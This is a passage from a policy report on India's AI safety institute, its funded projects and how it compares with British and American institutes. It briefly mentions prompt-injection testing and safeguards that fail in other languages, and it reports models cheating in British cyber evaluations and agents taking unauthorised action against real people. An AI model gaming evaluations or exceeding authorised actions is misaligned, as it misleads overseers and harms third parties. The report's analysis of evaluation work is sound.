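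Adapting to new forgeries is a problem for detectors in India. *Are Detectors Fair to Indian IP-AIGC?* (2025) tested detectors on AI-edited pictures and videos of Indian people in which the person remained recognisable. Extra training made strong detectors more accurate on familiar kinds of edits but less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Saakshya's results on forgeries from generators absent from its training data will therefore matter more than its accuracy on that data.

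The other two deepfake projects have narrower uses. AI Vishleshak also detects forged handwritten signatures, and its partner, a state forensic service, is an obvious first user. IIT Kharagpur's system is meant to detect cloned voices in real time, presumably to warn people during a call.

### Gender bias in farming chatbots

Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, and Karya, which provides paid data work to people in low-income communities, are testing language models that give farming advice. A chatbot might assume that the farmer is a man, or tell a woman to ask her husband before she changes crops. It could also give a woman accurate but useless advice, such as recommending a loan that requires land in the farmer's own name, which many women do not have.

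The two organisations plan to publish benchmarks that anyone can use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, so that developers can compare models or check whether a new version has improved. The project's title includes "fair data work", so the project also covers how the people who produce the data are treated.

A separate study by the International Food Policy Research Institute, *How accurately do the large language models powering chatbots respond to questions*, shows how such a test can work. Researchers put questions to several models, asked for answers suited to WhatsApp, which many Indian farmers use, and compared the answers for clarity, accuracy and attention to gender. One of the sample questions in Hugging Face's *Assessment of how well Large Language Models (LLMs) answer questions* is whether women farmers in India can have the same access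 as men to inputs such as seed. A good answer has to cover both the law and local custom, since a woman may have a legal right that her family or village does not respect.

Digital Futures Lab had already spent a year on interviews, field visits and workshops about gender in Indian-language models for *From Code to Consequence*. That work should help it write realistic questions. Neither organisation appears to have published results from the funded project.

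### The risk and audit tools

Track-LLM is meant to fill gaps in existing governance tests for language models, especially in testing how organisations deploy them. A model that is harmless for summarising meeting notes can be dangerous when used to advise patients, so testing the model alone can miss the risk. The official description gives no method.

CivicDataLab's *ParakhAI* describes a cycle of public consultation, development, deployment and assessment for systems that help decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a punishment. People affected by these systems can report discrimination or exclusion as part of the cycle. CivicDataLab wants to adapt this to users' languages, digital skills and access to smartphones. It expects the framework to "enforce" the cycle, but a toolkit cannot make a government department consult anyone. The department would have to volunteer or be legally required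 to do so.

Anvil is a penetration testing tool, meaning it attacks a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Testing a chatbot could involve hiding instructions in a document to see whether the model follows them, or trying to extract private data. Anvil seems the closest of the thirteen projects to the concerns officials raised about AI agents in 2026, though its title refers only to language models and generative AI.

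### The stress-testing call

In October 2025 IndiaAI invited proposals for tools that test how AI systems behave under extreme conditions such as natural disasters, cyberattacks and corrupted data. Stress testing had already been a theme of the second round, but none of the winning projects had that label. The *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* required proposals to cover at least two of four areas: data and model behaviour, system operations, safety and fairness, and security and privacy. A team could, for instance, test whether a hospital's chatbot still gives safe advice when patients mix Hindi and English and the chatbot loses its connection to the drug database.

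For the stress-testing call, IndiaAI would pay at most ₹1 crore per project for one year. The pillar's entire budget would cover 20 projects at that maximum. IndiaAI would not pay for hardware such as servers or laptops, and it would not supply computing power, although GPUs take the largest share of the mission's budget. In the first round, it had also refused to supply hardware, but it had allowed projects to last up to two years.

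Like the terms for the Cells, these terms favour universities with their own computing hardware, and they make it hard to test large models, which need a lot of computing power. Teams also needed prior approval to work with a foreign partner. They would keep the intellectual property, but IndiaAI reserved the right to take it over without compensation in the interest of Indian sovereignty. That could put off a startup that hopes to sell its tool.

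The call seems to have produced no awards by October 2026, when Shrivastava counted 13 projects, the same number as in the first two rounds.

### Vatsa's criticism

At the conference where Shrivastava gave that figure, Vatsa said that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", Business Standard reported. Taken literally, this is wrong. A year earlier, *Genm* (Thakral, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), which Vatsa co-authored, introduced a benchmark for unlearning in image generators. It scores a model on five things: whether it forgets the target, keeps related concepts, keeps unrelated ones, still forgets the target under indirect prompts, and still forgets it under deliberate attacks. In *About the Challenge*, the organisers of the accompanying competition thank IndiaAI for its support.

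*RupeeBias* (2026) lists four benchmarks that test language models for bias involving caste, religion and other Indian categories, although the teams behind them may not all be based in India. It adds its own test of economic advice, with 87 Indian demographic identifiers and prompts in English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In August 2026, the IIT Madras research group AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform that evaluates AI systems under Indian conditions. The platform covers safety, speech and legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

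Vatsa probably meant something narrower. He added that no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India, a complaint about adoption. Genμ would not fully address this, because several of its authors work outside India and it tests an image generator favoured by American and European researchers on subjects such as dog breeds.

The thirteen projects were not set up to close this gap. Most aim to produce methods or software, and only the Digital Futures Lab and Karya project has benchmarking in its title. None of the official descriptions mentions measuring dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, which some foreign institutes do. The stress-testing call excluded "one-off benchmarks lacking reusability", though a reusable benchmark inside a working tool could still have qualified. If developers adopt a benchmark from these projects, it will most likely be one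 for farming advice.

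## Comparison with the British and American institutes, and the international network

A central task of the British and American institutes is measuring the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models. Both started as AI safety institutes and have since changed their names.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The title of the government's announcement linked AI security risks to economic growth. The institute had tested models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers in 2024, so the new name probably changed its image more than its work.

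The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. That month Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, told it to write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The new name fits those instructions and the Trump administration's emphasis on innovation.

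| | India | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | IndiaAI Mission, under MeitY; formal constitution still to come | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Budget | None of its own; ₹20.46 crore over five years for the whole pillar | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 |
| Staff | None announced | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | No published total |
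| Access to unreleased models | None announced | Yes, by agreement with developers | Yes, by agreement with developers |
| Main risks studied | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, security of generative AI | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control, manipulation of people | National security risks, including cyberattacks |
| Published output | None under its own name; papers and tools from funded teams | Model evaluations, a trends report, open-source testing tools | Draft testing guidance, some model assessments |
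| Regulatory power | None | None | None |

### Money, staff and access

Britain's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, or about ₹790 crore at ₹120 to the pound. The closest Indian equivalent, the allocation for the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, averages about ₹4.1 crore a year, so the British budget is nearly 200 times as large. Lower salaries in India narrow the gap, but chips and access to foreign models cost much the same everywhere.

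The January 2025 announcement did not increase the pillar's allocation. Eight days later, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology reported the same figure of ₹20.46 crore to Parliament in *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025). The pillar may not receive that much, because the government has spent far less on the mission than it planned. According to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government cut its 2025–26 estimate for the whole mission from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If the pillar kept its 0.2 per cent share, it would have just under ₹2 crore for 2026–27.

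The American centre is a more realistic comparison. Congress gave it "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. That is about ₹90 crore at ₹90 to the dollar, or 22 times the pillar's yearly average, but about a ninth of the British budget. NIST asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

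NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024 and that it later renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards so that its testers can see what the models can do. Specialists from other government agencies can take part in the evaluations.

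Like India's hub-and-spoke institute, CAISI is a fairly small centre that borrows expertise from elsewhere. The main difference is that CAISI has models to test. It gets them through voluntary agreements, so India could seek the same access without a new law. Developers also work with foreign governments, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do with the British institute. But the British and American institutes both had specialists who could make use of the models, and India would probably have to show that it did too.

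### What one British evaluation required

Evaluators usually limit how much computing power an AI agent may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, raised those limits for advanced models on seven benchmarks. Success rates rose by up to 25 per cent, with the largest gains in cybersecurity and software development, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models benefited most. A test that allows too little computing power can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and the error may grow as models improve.

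An example with invented numbers shows how the cost rises with the token limit. A benchmark has 100 tasks, and the agent attempts each one five times because its behaviour varies. If every attempt uses the full limit of one million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), the test uses 500 million tokens, which cost $2,500 at $5 per million. With a limit of ten million tokens per attempt, the cost is $25,000. Seven such benchmarks would cost $175,000 for a single model, or about ₹1.6 crore. IndiaAI offered at most ₹1 crore for an entire stress-testing project. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

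The British institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. India subsidises computing power as well, but over 85 per cent of the more than ₹1,100 crore it has paid out went towards building Indian generative models, according to the Takshashila Institution. IndiaAI could reserve some of this capacity for testing, but teams in the stress-testing call had to find their own computing power.

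Access to models is a separate problem. Any laboratory can pay to use a released model, but its safeguards may block a simulated cyberattack, and the test would then measure those safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability. Testing a model before release requires the developer's consent. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement in simulations of multi-step cyberattacks. Shrivastava was also worried about Mythos, but India had no institute that could examine it.

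Skilled staff matter because test results can be misleading and the tests themselves can be dangerous. In July 2026 the British institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so staff have to check how a model reached its answer. Later, during a routine cyber test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since made its testing environment more secure, but said in October that work remained.

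An IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell, which may have only four people, should not be running attack agents on its own.

It could still do simpler tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, many of whom have little money. It covers automatically marked tests that use existing benchmarks, and recommends tools such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which come with many benchmarks installed. Evaluators should compare a sample of the automatic marks with human judgements, because automation skews tests towards whatever is easy to score. The guide leaves open whether cheaper versions of expensive tests are good practice. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something, an approach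 a Cell could follow.

### Present harms and frontier risks

India has good reasons to concentrate on other risks. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* propose to govern uses of AI instead of the underlying technology, and ask regulators to put "real and present harm" first. They give particular attention to women, who suffer most from deepfakes, and to children, whom recommendation algorithms can keep hooked. Spending money on these problems may well help more people in India than spending the same amount to repeat a British cyber test. But the Guidelines also list loss of control over AI and threats to national security among the main risks.

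India can probably contribute most by testing models in different languages. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the international network agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison in English but answer the same question in Odia. Finding such failures requires Odia speakers who know the subject, but far less computing power than a long test of an agent. It would also help developers understand the dangers of their most advanced models, so work on present harms and work on frontier risks partly overlap.

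Industry experts made a similar case in October 2026, after President Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The experts wanted India to write its own framework, suited to its languages and scale, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026). They agreed that it should cover deepfakes and cyberattacks, but not on whether voluntary measures would be enough.

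The institute could also speak for developing countries. Sahiba expected it to be the first of its kind in the Global South and a bridge between rich and poor countries. The first claim is now doubtful, as Kenya is already in the international network and India is not. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that developing countries needed to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance. That applies to India too, as other governments will take its views on testing more seriously if it can test models itself.

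The main objection to India's focus is that an institute that cannot test frontier models must rely on others' findings. Most countries do this, and the British institute publishes a great deal, but institutes also hold back sensitive details. The Canadian institute recommends withholding material such as cyber test questions, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Foreign institutes also choose their own questions. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. An Indian bank might also want to know whether the model's safeguards work in Tamil.

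India could reduce this dependence by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The British institute found in July 2026 that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Indian researchers would still need computing power and would be testing these models after release, but they would be only months behind the frontier.

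### The international network

The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where India was one of 27 countries that joined the EU in a ministerial statement supporting cooperation on AI safety. The American institute founded the network that November, and its members met in San Francisco on the 20th and 21st. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

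Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised members to choose work that benefits from collaboration, such as agreeing on what a company's safety framework should contain. Joint testing is another example, because institutes can compare methods and find out why their results differ. In July 2025 the British institute reported on a joint exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, in order to improve the tests themselves.

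At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected a closer focus on the science of testing, which has to keep pace with AI.

The network's members want different things from it. The British government stresses public trust and the adoption of AI. NIST wants the network to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence", an aim that could be awkward for India, which hopes to speak for the developing world.

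India is not a member of the international network. The British government's December 2025 list, the lists that the British institute and NIST published in February 2026, and the list in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) all name the same ten members. None mentions observers, so there is no sign that India is one.

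The *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommend that the institute "anchor India's participation" in the network, although the phrase sounds as though India already takes part. Participants in Ikigai Law's roundtable likewise called joining the network essential, without suggesting that India had done so.

India was still missing from the network's list of members five months after it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The network had planned to meet at the summit to compare lessons and agree its next priorities, and Indian officials may have attended that meeting.

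No official appears to have explained why India has not joined. One possible reason is that the network consists of government bodies and India has not yet formally constituted its institute. If so, India could designate an existing centre, as Singapore did.

Indian researchers can use the network's guidance, which is public, but staying outside the network limits their influence over future guidance. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members planned further guidance with particular attention to AI agents, the systems that most worried Indian officials that autumn. The members have also agreed that tests should cover more languages, and India could contribute a lot to that work.
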